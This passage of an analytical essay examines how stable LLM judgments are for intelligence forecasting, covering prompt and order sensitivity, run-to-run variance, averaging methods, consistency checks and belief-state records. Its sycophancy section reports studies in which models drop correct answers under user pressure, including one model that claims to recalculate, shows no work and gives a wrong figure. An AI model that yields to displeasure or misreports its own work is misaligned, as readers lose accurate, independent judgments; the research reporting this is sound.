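*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) offers an explanation for why rewording a prompt can change a model's answer. Each layer of a model represents the prompt as long lists of numbers. The researchers found that the lists for paraphrases did not cluster together, as they would if the model treated the paraphrases as the same question. The further apart two lists are, the more the probabilities of the next token can differ. The template around a question also contributed more to the token scores than the question did, which may be why a change of format can matter as much as a change of words.

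### Facts from threat reports

Extracting facts from a report should leave much less room for taste than advising a president. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 reports about hacking campaigns. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, and the longest had more than 21,000. The models had to extract the hacking group's name, the campaign's starting date, the software vulnerabilities the group exploited and how it got into the target. In a second task, they received only a group's name and description and had to supply facts such as its home country from memory.

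To measure consistency, the researchers ran each task ten times at temperature zero with the same seed and calculated an interval for the average accuracy. The widest interval was 0.02 for extraction and 0.06 for the memory task, where Gemini's success at recalling vulnerabilities ranged from 0.19 to 0.25. The paper counts this variation as inconsistency, which is strictly correct, but it is small for extraction. Like overall benchmark scores, the intervals describe accuracy over the whole collection, so they don't show how often the answer for a single report changed between runs.

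Changing the prompt had a bigger effect than repeating it. When the researchers added a few worked examples, which contained no information about the report being analysed, Gemini's and Mistral's accuracy at naming the hacking group fell from 0.89 to 0.82. Mistral's accuracy at recalling the group's home country fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The comparison is rough because the second test left out the reports the examples came from.

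Mezzi and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's confidence was justified. They could not do this for the other two models, which did not expose their token probabilities. They calculated confidence by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in each answer, then measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For extraction with no examples, the gap ranged from 0.13 for attack methods to 0.28 for vulnerabilities. For recalling vulnerabilities, the gap reached 0.91 after the model was trained further on the task, so the model was close to certain and almost always wrong. Such a model would also be very consistent, so consistent answers still need to be checked for accuracy.

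### The same folder in a different order

An analyst may not notice that the order of her documents has changed. A search tool ranks them afresh for each query, and a shared folder may be sorted by date or name. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) gave 18 models the same material in six orders in May 2026. They counted a question as flipped if the six orders produced more than one answer. In the tests most like an analyst's folder, they shuffled short passages or whole documents.

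| Model | Flipped when passages moved | Flipped when documents moved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 11% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 23% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 33% |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 40% | 27% |
| Average of all 18 | 41% | 26% |

More capable models flipped less, and the relationship was strong, so models released since May may well do better.

The table overstates the effect of order, because some answers would have changed anyway. The researchers measured this for two Gemini models by sending the same questions six times at temperature zero, with the passages in a fixed order. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more than one answer to 11% of them with the order fixed and to 20% with the passages shuffled. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 15% and 21%. So more than half of the apparent order effect was ordinary run-to-run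 variation. The share could be higher for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, whose interfaces rejected a temperature of zero. Many of the other questions called for a short written answer, which the researchers compared as text, so a few flips may also be differences only in phrasing.

The remaining effect is real and comes from the language model's attention mechanism, which sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it, based partly on their positions. According to *Towards Order Fairness* (2026), moving a document changes the attention weights, which changes the probability of each answer.

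Asking a model how sure it is gives little warning that it may change its answer. In seven models that Paruchuri and colleagues tested, the flip rate exceeded the model's stated doubt by 9 to 62 percentage points. Attempts to reduce flips had mixed results. Instructing Gemini 3.1 Pro to restate the evidence in a standard form before answering cut its flips on the medical questions from 30% to 18%, but raised Flash's from 26% to 30%. Letting Pro reason for longer also reduced flips on these hard questions but had almost no effect on easier ones.

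Order effects also make it harder to explain changes that have a good cause, such as new evidence. When an analyst puts a new report at the top of the folder, every other report moves down one place. She has both added evidence and moved the old evidence, so she cannot tell which mattered by comparing the model's answers before and after.

### A reader who disagrees

Developers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to give in to its user. This is a serious problem in intelligence work because readers often have a policy at stake. But a model that never revises its judgments is no better, and the experiments show both faults, sometimes in the same model.

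Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave each model advice from a second model, told it what percentage of questions the second model supposedly got right, and asked for a final answer. The second model did not exist, so the researchers could set its advice and accuracy themselves. They showed the first model its original answer in half of the trials and hid it in the other half.

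Most of the detailed results concern Google's Gemma 3 12B. When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. Without advice, it never switched when its first answer was visible, but the published averages imply that it switched in roughly one trial in eight when the answer was hidden, through chance and small differences in the prompt. Showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 points, though the answer was no better supported than before.

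Bayes' rule gives the right size for a revision. Suppose a model is 80% sure of option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks option A:

$$P(B \mid \text{advice A}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 63\%$$

The model should lose about 17 points of confidence and stay with B. With its first answer hidden, Gemma reduced its confidence by 2.58 times the correct amount on average, which in this example would take it to about 37% and reverse the answer. When the advice agreed with Gemma, its confidence changed by close to the correct amount (1.10 times). On a question with two options, an adviser who is right half the time is no more useful than a coin toss, yet Gemma still switched more often than not after such advice whenever its initial confidence was below about 77%.

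Kumaran and colleagues also found the tendency to keep a visible answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the overreaction to criticism in GPT-4o. Questions about city latitudes are very different from questions about troop movements, but one implication seems likely to apply to both. If the analyst adds a new report to last month's conversation, the model has its old forecast in view and may change it too little, which is the error that the directive's objectivity standard warns against. In a fresh conversation, the same report might change the forecast much more.

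The advice in that experiment at least claimed to be evidence. A bare "Are you sure?" does not, and it can do good or harm. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) separates the two effects. If a model is right on a share $a$ of questions, drops right answers at a rate $k$ when challenged and repairs wrong ones at a rate $c$, then the challenge gains $(1-a)c$ and loses $ak$. It improves accuracy only when

$$a < \frac{c}{c+k}$$

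*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports on two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. Under pushback, they abandoned right answers 41.8% and 43.1% of the time but corrected wrong ones only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. At these rates, pushback would improve accuracy only if the models were right on fewer than about a quarter of the questions, and nobody would use a model that inaccurate. Pushback is more likely to help larger models and models with space to think. In *Room to Reconsider*, allowing a full reply after the challenge raised the correction rate by 6 to 31 points and changed the rate of abandoning right answers far less. A form that demands a one-word answer may therefore make a model look more easily swayed by pressure than it is.

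Huang and Zhang ran the most thorough test of recent models, with about 760,000 controlled trials on eleven of them. They replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line from a user, and asked again. A matching trial left the line out, so they could subtract the changed answers that would have occurred anyway. On the moral stories, how often the models changed their answers depended greatly on whether the user stated the opposite opinion or only questioned the answer.

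| Model | Extra switches when the user states the opposite opinion | Extra switches when the user mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Neither measurably changed Claude Opus 5's judgments. For the other models, the effect was about 40 points larger on stories where the model's own answers were already divided. Analysts spend most of their time on questions like these, so an average score will usually understate the risk. Judgments on clear cases could also change. In all 21 of its trial answers, Sonnet 5 had judged it acceptable to pour water on an open wound to clean it, but one sentence of contrary opinion changed the verdict to "wrong".

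Two models responded differently to the same pressure on arithmetic problems. Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation, and most of the replies that showed this work reached the correct conclusion. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite view. In one exchange, it said it was recalculating but showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong figure.

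ICD 203 allows what Sonnet 4.6 did but not what Haiku 4.5 did. A reader's displeasure is neither new information about State A nor a new way of reasoning about the existing information. If that displeasure caused the change, an analyst writing an honest change note would have to say that the estimate fell because a customer disliked it. The directive's general standards also require analysis to be independent of political considerations, so the analyst could not publish the new figure even with that note.

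A reader who dislikes an estimate may still have a valid objection. If he points out that the fuel report describes a different brigade, the analyst should revise her estimate and give that as the reason. The reason would be equally good if it came from someone who liked the original figure. If she could not justify the revision in the change note without mentioning who objected, she should keep the original judgment.

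### A new model behind the same prompt

There is less evidence on the effects of replacing a model. The most direct comparison is in the table above, where Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 are older and newer versions in one product line. On the same stories, the extra switches caused by a contrary opinion rose from 2.9 points with Sonnet 4.6 to 25.5 with Sonnet 5, while those caused by mild questioning fell from 15.2 to 4.0. If an agency had tested Sonnet 4.6 and concluded that analysts could safely mention a policymaker's view in the prompt, upgrading to Sonnet 5 would have made that conclusion false, even with the same prompt and procedure. However, these figures describe how the two versions respond to pressure, and Huang and Zhang did not set out to measure how many forecasts or verdicts an upgrade changes by itself.

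Switching to another company's model can change individual answers considerably. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the same rationales with an agreement of 0.59, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The study's main correlation across forecasters changed little, from 0.51 to 0.54. That is stable enough for a researcher studying the overall pattern, but not for an analyst who needs the answer to a single question to stay the same.

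A user may not know that a model has been replaced. Paruchuri and colleagues warn that providers can update a model without changing its version name, so they give the dates of their tests, 4 to 25 May 2026, as well as the model names. A change note that gives only the model's name could describe two different systems as one.

When a provider retires a commercial model, an agency can no longer reproduce the model's judgments, because the parameters are on the provider's servers. The agency may still have the prompt, the folder and the answer. These records show that the model wrote 60% on a certain day, but only further runs could have shown whether 60% was its usual answer or a rare one. The analyst also cannot run the old model on a report that arrived last week, and so loses the simplest way to separate the effect of the new evidence from that of the new model.

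Saving the full conversation does not entirely solve this, because part of it may be unreadable. GPT-6 Astra always reasons before it answers. To replay its conversations faithfully, Huang and Zhang had to send back an encrypted record of that reasoning, which they could store but not read. An agency that kept only the visible text would lose part of what produced the judgment, even if the model was still in service.

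## Telling a real change from run-to-run variation

The analyst's forecast fell from 60% to 50% overnight, and the passing of a quiet day explains about half a point of that. Before she looks for a reason for the other nine and a half points, she needs to know how much the model's forecasts differ when nothing has changed. She can find out by running the model several times on the same folder.

### How far apart two runs can be by chance

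The usual measure of scatter is the standard deviation. If $K$ runs give the forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_K$, with an average of $\bar p$, it is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2}$$

For the invented case, take $s$ to be 9.4 percentage points. Murphy measured that average for Gemini 3.1 Pro on prediction-market questions when the agent kept no structured record of its beliefs. (With such a record, the figure was the 3 points mentioned earlier.)

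When she compares two single runs, both of them scatter, so their difference scatters more than either. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, adds up for independent quantities. The variance of the difference is therefore $s^2 + s^2$, and its standard deviation is $s\sqrt2$, or 13.3 points. If the differences follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero:

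$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 9.4 \approx 26 \text{ points}$$

Martin Bland's *What is the origin of the formula for repeatablity?* derives the same limit for any two measurements of one subject. A drop of nine and a half points is well within that limit. Two runs on an unchanged folder would differ by at least that much nearly half the time.

Averaging $K$ independent runs reduces the standard deviation from $s$ to $s/\sqrt K$. The table shows the effect when the model's long-run average is 60% on both days.

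| Runs averaged each day | 95% of chance differences lie within | Chance that one day's average falls below 55% | Chance that the two days land in different bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 points | 30% | 47% |
| 5 | 12 points | 12% | 21% |
| 10 | 8 points | 5% | 9% |
| 30 | 5 points | 0.2% | 0.4% |

In the first row, about 69% of single runs would be "likely", 24% "roughly even chance", 6% "unlikely" and 2% "very likely", so anyone who publishes a single run would often need a different word if they ran it again. The runs disagree more often because their average, 60%, is close to the edge of its band. But even with an average of 67.5%, the middle of "likely", two runs would land in different bands about 32% of the time.

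With this much scatter, she would need eight runs a day for a gap of nine and a half points to exceed the 95% limit, and about 14 runs a day for an 80% chance of detecting a true change of ten points. If a smaller test finds no difference, the judgment may still have changed. With a thousand runs a day, even a one-point difference would exceed the limit, but readers don't need a change note for a difference that small.

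If Monday's published figure came from one run, averaging many runs on Tuesday does not reduce the variation in Monday's figure, and the limit never falls below 18 points. It is better to run the old and new folders several times each, with the same model, prompt and settings. If the old folder now averages 52%, Monday's 60% was high by chance, and the change note should describe the revision as a correction.

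### What the calculation assumes

The runs have to be independent. Ten answers in one conversation are not, because the model can see its earlier answers.

The normal distribution is a reasonable approximation in the middle of the scale but fails near the ends. With an average of 5% and the same $s$, the normal distribution would put 30% of forecasts below zero. It also fails when runs split into two groups, as they might if one opening argument leads to a forecast of 60% and another to 40%.

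The biggest weakness is probably the value of $s$. Murphy's 9.4 points is an average over many questions, with market prices in the prompt, and his question about WorldAtlas had a spread of 20 points. An analyst should measure the scatter on her own question, but five runs give only a rough estimate, and the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times what she finds. If she estimates $s$ from five runs on each day, the multiplier should rise from 1.96 to 2.31, which raises the limit from 12 points to about 14. Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from one run might be enough to estimate the scatter that comes from rounding, but rounding usually accounts for the smaller part of the total.

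### Combining several runs into one forecast

The most detailed comparison of methods is in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system from Bridgewater AIA Labs. Several agents research each question separately, and the system combines their forecasts. The report measures accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

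Averaging improves this score because squaring the errors gives large misses extra weight. A forecaster who answers 0% or 100% at random will score 0.5 on average, while the average of those two answers, 50%, scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. The results below are from ten runs of each method on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run chosen at random | 0.1182 |
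| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| A model searches for facts that settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Average of log-odds, pushed away from 50% | 0.1085 |
| Mean, pushed away from 50% | 0.1076 |

Most of the benefit came by the fifth run. In another comparison, the report also gives 0.1199 for single runs, presumably from a different random draw, so the smallest gaps in the table may mean little.

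A forecast of $p$ corresponds to odds of $o = p/(1-p)$, and log-odds are the logarithm of those odds. If $K$ runs give odds of $o_1, \dots, o_K$, averaging their log-odds, with an optional stretching factor $d$, gives combined odds $\hat o$ such that

$$\log \hat o = d \times \frac{\log o_1 + \dots + \log o_K}{K}$$

Suppose one run gives 50% and another gives 98%. Their mean is 74%. Their odds are 1 to 1 and 49 to 1, and with $d=1$ the rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is 7 to 1, or 87.5%. An analyst would report the first result as "likely" and the second as "very likely". For forecasts of 50% and 60%, both methods give 55%, so the choice matters mainly when a run is close to certainty. Either method is defensible, but an agency that switches between them will change judgments without any new evidence.

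Setting $d$ above 1 pushes the forecast away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. One reason to extremize is that averaging different people's probabilities tends to produce an underconfident result, as the review *Forecasting* (2020) explains. Suppose two agents start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence and moves to 80%. Someone who knew both pieces would be at 94%, but the average is 80%. This reason is weak for an analyst whose runs all read the same folder. Alur and colleagues extremize for a different reason, which is that language models generally hedge towards 50%, and they use $d=\sqrt3$.

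Extremizing can improve accuracy, but it makes runs less consistent. With that factor, 50% stays at 50% but 60% becomes 67%, so a ten-point gap between two runs grows to 17 points. Extremizing also makes a forecast worse when it starts on the wrong side of 50%.

Having another model combine the runs is the least settled method. The version that only read the ten forecasts gave outliers too much weight and did worse than the mean. The successful version listed the points on which the agents disagreed, searched for facts to settle them, and replaced the mean only when its confidence in the revision was high. In Murphy's preliminary tests on ForecastBench, a similar design did worse than the mean. His agent's accuracy improved as he averaged more runs, up to five, and averaging in log-odds gave a small further benefit.

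The plain mean also suits an analyst who must explain changes, because she can recompute it. A reconciling model's answer, by contrast, varies from run to run, and any search the model makes may add evidence that the earlier product lacked.

### Errors that every run shares

Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between runs. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, set out the identity behind this. For an outcome $y$ of 0 or 1 and $B$ forecasts,

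$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}(p_b-y)^2-\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}(p_b-\bar p)^2$$

The squared error of an averaged forecast equals the average squared error of the runs minus their variance. Suppose five runs put the probability of an invasion at 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, and the army stays at home. The runs' average squared error is 0.365 and their variance is 0.005, so the average forecast of 60% has a squared error of 0.360. Averaging gives an analyst a much more stable forecast but barely reduces its error.

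Mixing models can help if their mistakes differ. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best way to spend five forecasts per question, using five models and 113 questions from a forecasting tournament. The best combination was two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but replacing it lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where constant answers of 50% earn 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so alike. The researchers allowed at most three forecasts per model, so they did not test five from the best model. They also did not calculate margins of error, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the sizes of the differences.

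Letting models talk to each other doesn't replace using different models. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that deliberation improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model.

Using models from several companies may not add much variety either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 resolved questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without search. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. At that correlation, averaging three models reduces the scatter of their errors by about 8%, compared with 42% for independent errors.

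That figure overstates how alike the models are, though. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. If two forecasters each picked probabilities at random between 0 and 100%, on questions that came out "yes" half the time, their errors would correlate at 0.75. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a common fault. Averaging their forecasts still leaves an overestimate of 11 points. These are old models, and search would probably have helped them, but an analyst today would still need a record of past forecasts and outcomes to detect such a bias, because agreement between her runs can't reveal it.

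### Logical consistency checks

Intelligence questions can take years to resolve, so it would be useful to catch bad forecasts sooner. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ask a model several related questions and use ten rules to test whether its answers can all be right together. The table shows four of these rules applied to State A, along with the failure rates of o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

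| Check | What the answers should satisfy | Failures, prediction-site questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of invasion and of no invasion add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the question get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | Troops crossing the border is at least as likely as an invasion | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional | The chance of mobilisation, times the chance of invasion given mobilisation, equals the chance of both | 41% | 66% |

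To score a failure, the researchers treat the forecasts as betting prices and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For a question $x$ and its negation, where $F$ is the model's forecast, the profit is

$$V=-2\log\left(\sqrt{F(x)\,(1-F(\neg x))}+\sqrt{(1-F(x))\,F(\neg x)}\right)$$

If a model gives a 60% chance of invasion and a 50% chance of no invasion, $V$ is about 0.01, the researchers' threshold for failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but $V$ is nearly six times as large because errors near certainty cost a bettor more.

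The model answers each question in a separate run, so some of these failures are ordinary run-to-run variation. With a standard deviation of 9.4 points, two runs would differ by ten points or more about 45% of the time. A forecaster with that much variation but no logical fault would fail the paraphrase check nearly as often in the middle of the scale. O1-mini's variation may have been quite different, but an analyst who uses these checks should first average several runs of each question. Huang and Zhang also averaged over many answers in their similar check of newer models.

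Consistency gives some indication of accuracy. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, failure on the conditional check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from prediction sites and 0.71 on news questions. The simple negation check was much less predictive, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the pattern arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. The set of forecasters was also small.

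Forcing a model to be consistent was less useful. The researchers built a forecaster that asks related questions and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. It followed the enforced rules more closely, but it didn't reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate at predicting real outcomes. A forecaster can pass the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly by answering 50% to every question.

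Another of the ten rules, especially useful for changed judgments, requires today's forecast to equal the average of the forecasts the model would give after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely that news is. Suppose fuel convoys have an even chance of reaching the border by 1 June, and the model would give 80% if they did and 40% if they didn't. Its forecast today should then be 60%. An analyst who records the 80% and 40% forecasts in advance can later check whether news about the convoys changed the model's forecast as expected.

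### How consistent human experts are

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) collect cases in which doctors, judges and inspectors reach different decisions on identical facts. They call variation within one person "occasion noise", and run-to-run variation is the equivalent in a language model. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

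In The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on 'noise'*, Kahneman points out that noise can be seen only in a set of judgments, not in a single one. One-off questions are still subject to it. WBUR's *Cutting through the noise to explore human judgement* (2021) describes a singular event as a repeated event that happens only once. A person's forecast of one invasion would also have varied if someone could have asked her afresh. A human analyst remembers what she said on Monday, which makes her repeat answer look more reliable than it is. A model in a new conversation has no such memory, so its noise is far easier to measure.

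Measurements of intelligence personnel's consistency are fairly old or indirect. Samet (1975) studied how US Army captains interpreted the standard grades for a source's reliability and a report's credibility. The captains used differently graded reports to choose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, and separately gave each grade a probability. In a third of cases, the probabilities were equal or contradicted the choice, and the vast majority of the captains contradicted themselves at least once. Because the two tasks differed, the study tested coherence more than repeatability.

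People also disagree widely with one another. In *Better Together*, 15 raters scored 64 analytic reports on invented intelligence problems, using criteria drawn from ICD 203. Individual raters had poor reliability despite training, but group averages had good to excellent reliability. *Better Together* recommends at least three raters per product. An agency that replaces one human reviewer with one run of a model may therefore be no worse off, but several runs or several people would be better than either.

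Agencies have mostly tried to improve judgment through structured techniques. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) observes that agencies recommend these techniques without having rigorously tested them. Mandel has urged the intelligence community to look at statistical methods too, including averaging. None of these studies reports a standard deviation in percentage points for an analyst who forecasts the same event twice, so they provide no human figure to compare with Murphy's 9.4 points.

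### Variation as a warning and as a defect

Analysts may benefit from seeing the spread of the runs as well as their average. Ten runs that all give 60% have the same average as five that give 30% and five that give 90%, but the second set shows that something in the folder supports two very different readings. Alur and colleagues call the divergence of their agents' research paths both a bug and a feature, and their successful reconciling model used disagreements as a list of things to look up. An analyst who saw only the average of Murphy's five WorldAtlas runs would have missed the best argument in the set, the point about static maps, which only one run made.

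More spread between runs doesn't necessarily mean the forecast should be closer to 50%. Murphy tested a rule that pulled the average towards 50% when runs disagreed, fitted the strength of the pull to the data, and found that no pull worked best. However, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that trained combining methods can beat every model in a group by using disagreement as a signal, so the spread may contain information that a simple rule misses.

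Kahneman told Thought Economics that variability is productive where there is feedback and selection, as in evolution, and is noise where people looking at the same object should reach the same conclusion. An analyst who reads ten runs, finds out why two of them differ from the rest and checks the disputed fact is selecting among them. A reader who receives "likely" on Monday and "roughly even chance" on Tuesday cannot do this, because he sees only one run each time.

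The spread between runs is close to what the directive's confidence level is meant to convey. A forecast of 60% is an estimate of how likely the invasion is, while the spread describes how firmly the evidence and the model support that estimate. A wide spread is a good reason not to claim high confidence, but a narrow spread is much weaker evidence for claiming it, since a temperature of zero or a bias common to every run would also produce one.

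## Keeping a record of earlier judgments and their evidence

A model that starts a new conversation has no memory of the last one. Suppose the analyst published "likely" on 1 May and asks the same question again on 22 May. The model has no access to the earlier judgment, the reports behind it or the arguments she rejected unless she supplies them. Without them, it can still produce a forecast, but any comparison with the earlier product will be guesswork.

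### Supplying the past

The simplest remedy is to paste the old product into the prompt. This gives the model the exact wording that readers received, the baseline the seventh standard uses. But a finished product is a poor record of how its authors reached their conclusion, because it leaves out most of the reports they read and many of the questions they couldn't answer. Pasting it in also shows the model the old figure, which the model may then rely on too heavily.

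For a question it has assessed for years, an agency might let the model search an archive of products. Search tools often rank documents by how closely their meaning matches the query. Successive products on one question are very similar, so the tool may return March's assessment when the analyst needs May's. An agent that writes its own queries may also find different products on different runs. Looking up the latest product by question and publication date avoids both problems.

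The third option is a belief state, a structured record of the current probability, the evidence and the open questions, which the software carries from one step to the next. The idea of having a program store its reasons is much older than language models. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that kept each belief together with its justifications. A justification lists other beliefs that must hold, and sometimes beliefs that must not. The program accepts a belief as long as at least one of its justifications is valid. When a fact turns out to be wrong, the program finds the beliefs that depend on it and drops any left without a valid justification. It keeps the justifications on file so that it can restore those beliefs if the fact is accepted again.

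In the invented case, the belief that State A's lead brigade cannot advance far might rest on a report that it is short of fuel. If the report proves wrong, Doyle's program drops the belief, unless a report of destroyed bridges also supports it. The program can explain the change by tracing the links between the belief and the reports. But it was rigid, because it could only accept a belief or not, and someone had to state every justification formally. A language model can write its reasons in ordinary prose and attach a probability to its judgment, but its design doesn't guarantee that the probability follows from the reasons.

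### What recent designs store

Three forecasting systems from 2026 keep a belief state. One is Murphy's agent, which produced the WorldAtlas forecasts. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes another, an agent that periodically "folds" its research into a summary. The third is the test environment in *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is built from old prediction-market questions and dated news and includes an optional notebook.

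| | Murphy | Chai and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current view | Probability, plus low, medium or high confidence | Probability of each outcome and main conclusions | Probability of each outcome |
| Evidence | Lists for and against, with sources | Growing list of facts, figures and sources | Dated claims, each active or superseded |
| Reasons | Explanation of each update | Rationale linking evidence to probabilities | Notes on the quality of each claim |
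| Unfinished work | Open questions | To-do list | Open questions |
| Carried to | The next step of the same session | The next stage of the same session | The next forecast date |

Murphy's agent takes up to ten steps on a question. At each step, the model writes one reply that chooses the next action and updates the belief state. Its instructions are to let evidence accumulate, cite a search result for every item and explain why the probability moved. In an illustrative trace, the forecast starts at 65% because the event seems likely from the question alone. It falls to 40% after the model comments that a web page "contradicts initial assessment", then to 35% when other sources confirm the opposition. These comments resemble short change notes, but they describe changes within a few minutes of research, and nobody has published the earlier figures.

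The agent that Chai and colleagues built decides when to fold, usually after finishing one line of inquiry. Their trained versions folded about four times per question, with roughly three rounds of tool use between folds. At each fold, the agent overwrites its current view and to-do list but adds to its evidence and to a summary of its searches. The software then removes the raw search results and web pages from the model's context and restarts the model with only the question and the updated record.

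Overwriting the current view suits a forecaster, who needs only the latest number, but it is a serious drawback for an analyst, whose change note has to describe the old probability and its rationale. Saving a copy before each fold would easily solve this. A fold can also lose or distort a fact, leaving the rest of the run without the correct version. Chai and colleagues penalise invented or distorted records in training, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

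The notebook in Forecast-Dojo comes closest to what the seventh standard requires. Its main part is an evidence ledger, which lists the claims a judgment rests on. Each entry states a claim, the outcomes it makes more or less likely, the date of the evidence, and whether the claim is active or superseded. If later evidence overturns a claim, the model must mark the entry as superseded but leave it in place. The model must base its probability on the active entries.

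Each entry also has a note about the quality of the evidence. The instructions give the example of three articles that all cite the same press release. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and it can make one weak source look like three. Without the note, a model that returned to the question a week later could count the articles as three independent sources.

### Steadiness within one session

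Murphy tested the belief state by comparing his agent with a version that had the same search tools and kept the full history of its research, but wasn't instructed to produce a belief state. Both versions forecast about 400 questions, five times each. Half the questions came from prediction markets, and half concerned data such as share prices and temperatures. The table gives the results for the market questions. Accuracy is on the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

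| Model | Average spread without a belief state | Average spread with one | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 points | 3.0 points | +5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.5 points | 3.2 points | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | Slightly higher than without | −0.6 |

The spread is the standard deviation between trials on the same question. Reducing it from 9.4 to 3.0 points would lower the 95% limit for chance differences between two single runs from 26 points to about 8. The analyst's unexplained drop of 9.5 points, which is within the first limit, would exceed the second.

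Some of that reduction may come from how failed trials were recorded rather than from steadier judgment. If the comparison agent ran out of steps before submitting a forecast, the software recorded 50%, whereas an agent with a belief state kept its latest estimate. If four trials give 10% and the fifth fails, recording 50% for the failure produces a standard deviation of 18 points on that question, even though the four real forecasts are identical. Murphy left another model, Kimi K2.5, out of the results because its failures were an extreme case of this problem. It submitted only 6.2% of its market forecasts without a belief state and 82.4% with one.

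The result may not hold for questions without a market price. The five WorldAtlas forecasts had no price to start from and diverged widely, even though the agent kept a belief state. A belief state can help an agent organise what it finds, but it doesn't ensure that two agents will find the same information.

Murphy doesn't know why GPT-5.4 did not benefit. The change in its accuracy on market questions was small enough that it could be due to chance. He suggests that the structure may steady the Gemini models or help them write better search queries, but his experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. An agency would have to repeat the test on its own model and could not assume that any benefit would remain after the model was upgraded.

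A further test compared two versions of the Gemini 3.1 Pro agent on 100 new questions to see whether the model still needs its old search results once it has a belief state. One version kept everything, while the other kept only the latest belief state and the newest result. On the 92 questions where both versions finished both of their trials, the version that kept less scored 75.1 on the Brier Index and the other scored 72.7, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Discarding the old search results therefore did no detectable harm to the forecasts.

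Chai and colleagues found a similar benefit from folding. They gave Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters, 126 prediction-market questions that resolved between 31 August and 5 September 2026. Without extra training, folding lowered the model's Brier score from 0.221 to 0.193, compared with 0.134 for the market. The share of questions on which the model favoured the correct outcome rose only from 69.8% to 71.4%, a difference of two questions, so most of the gain came from better probabilities. The researchers did not report how much forecasts varied between repeated runs, so the result is evidence for accuracy only.

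### Notes that pass from one date to the next

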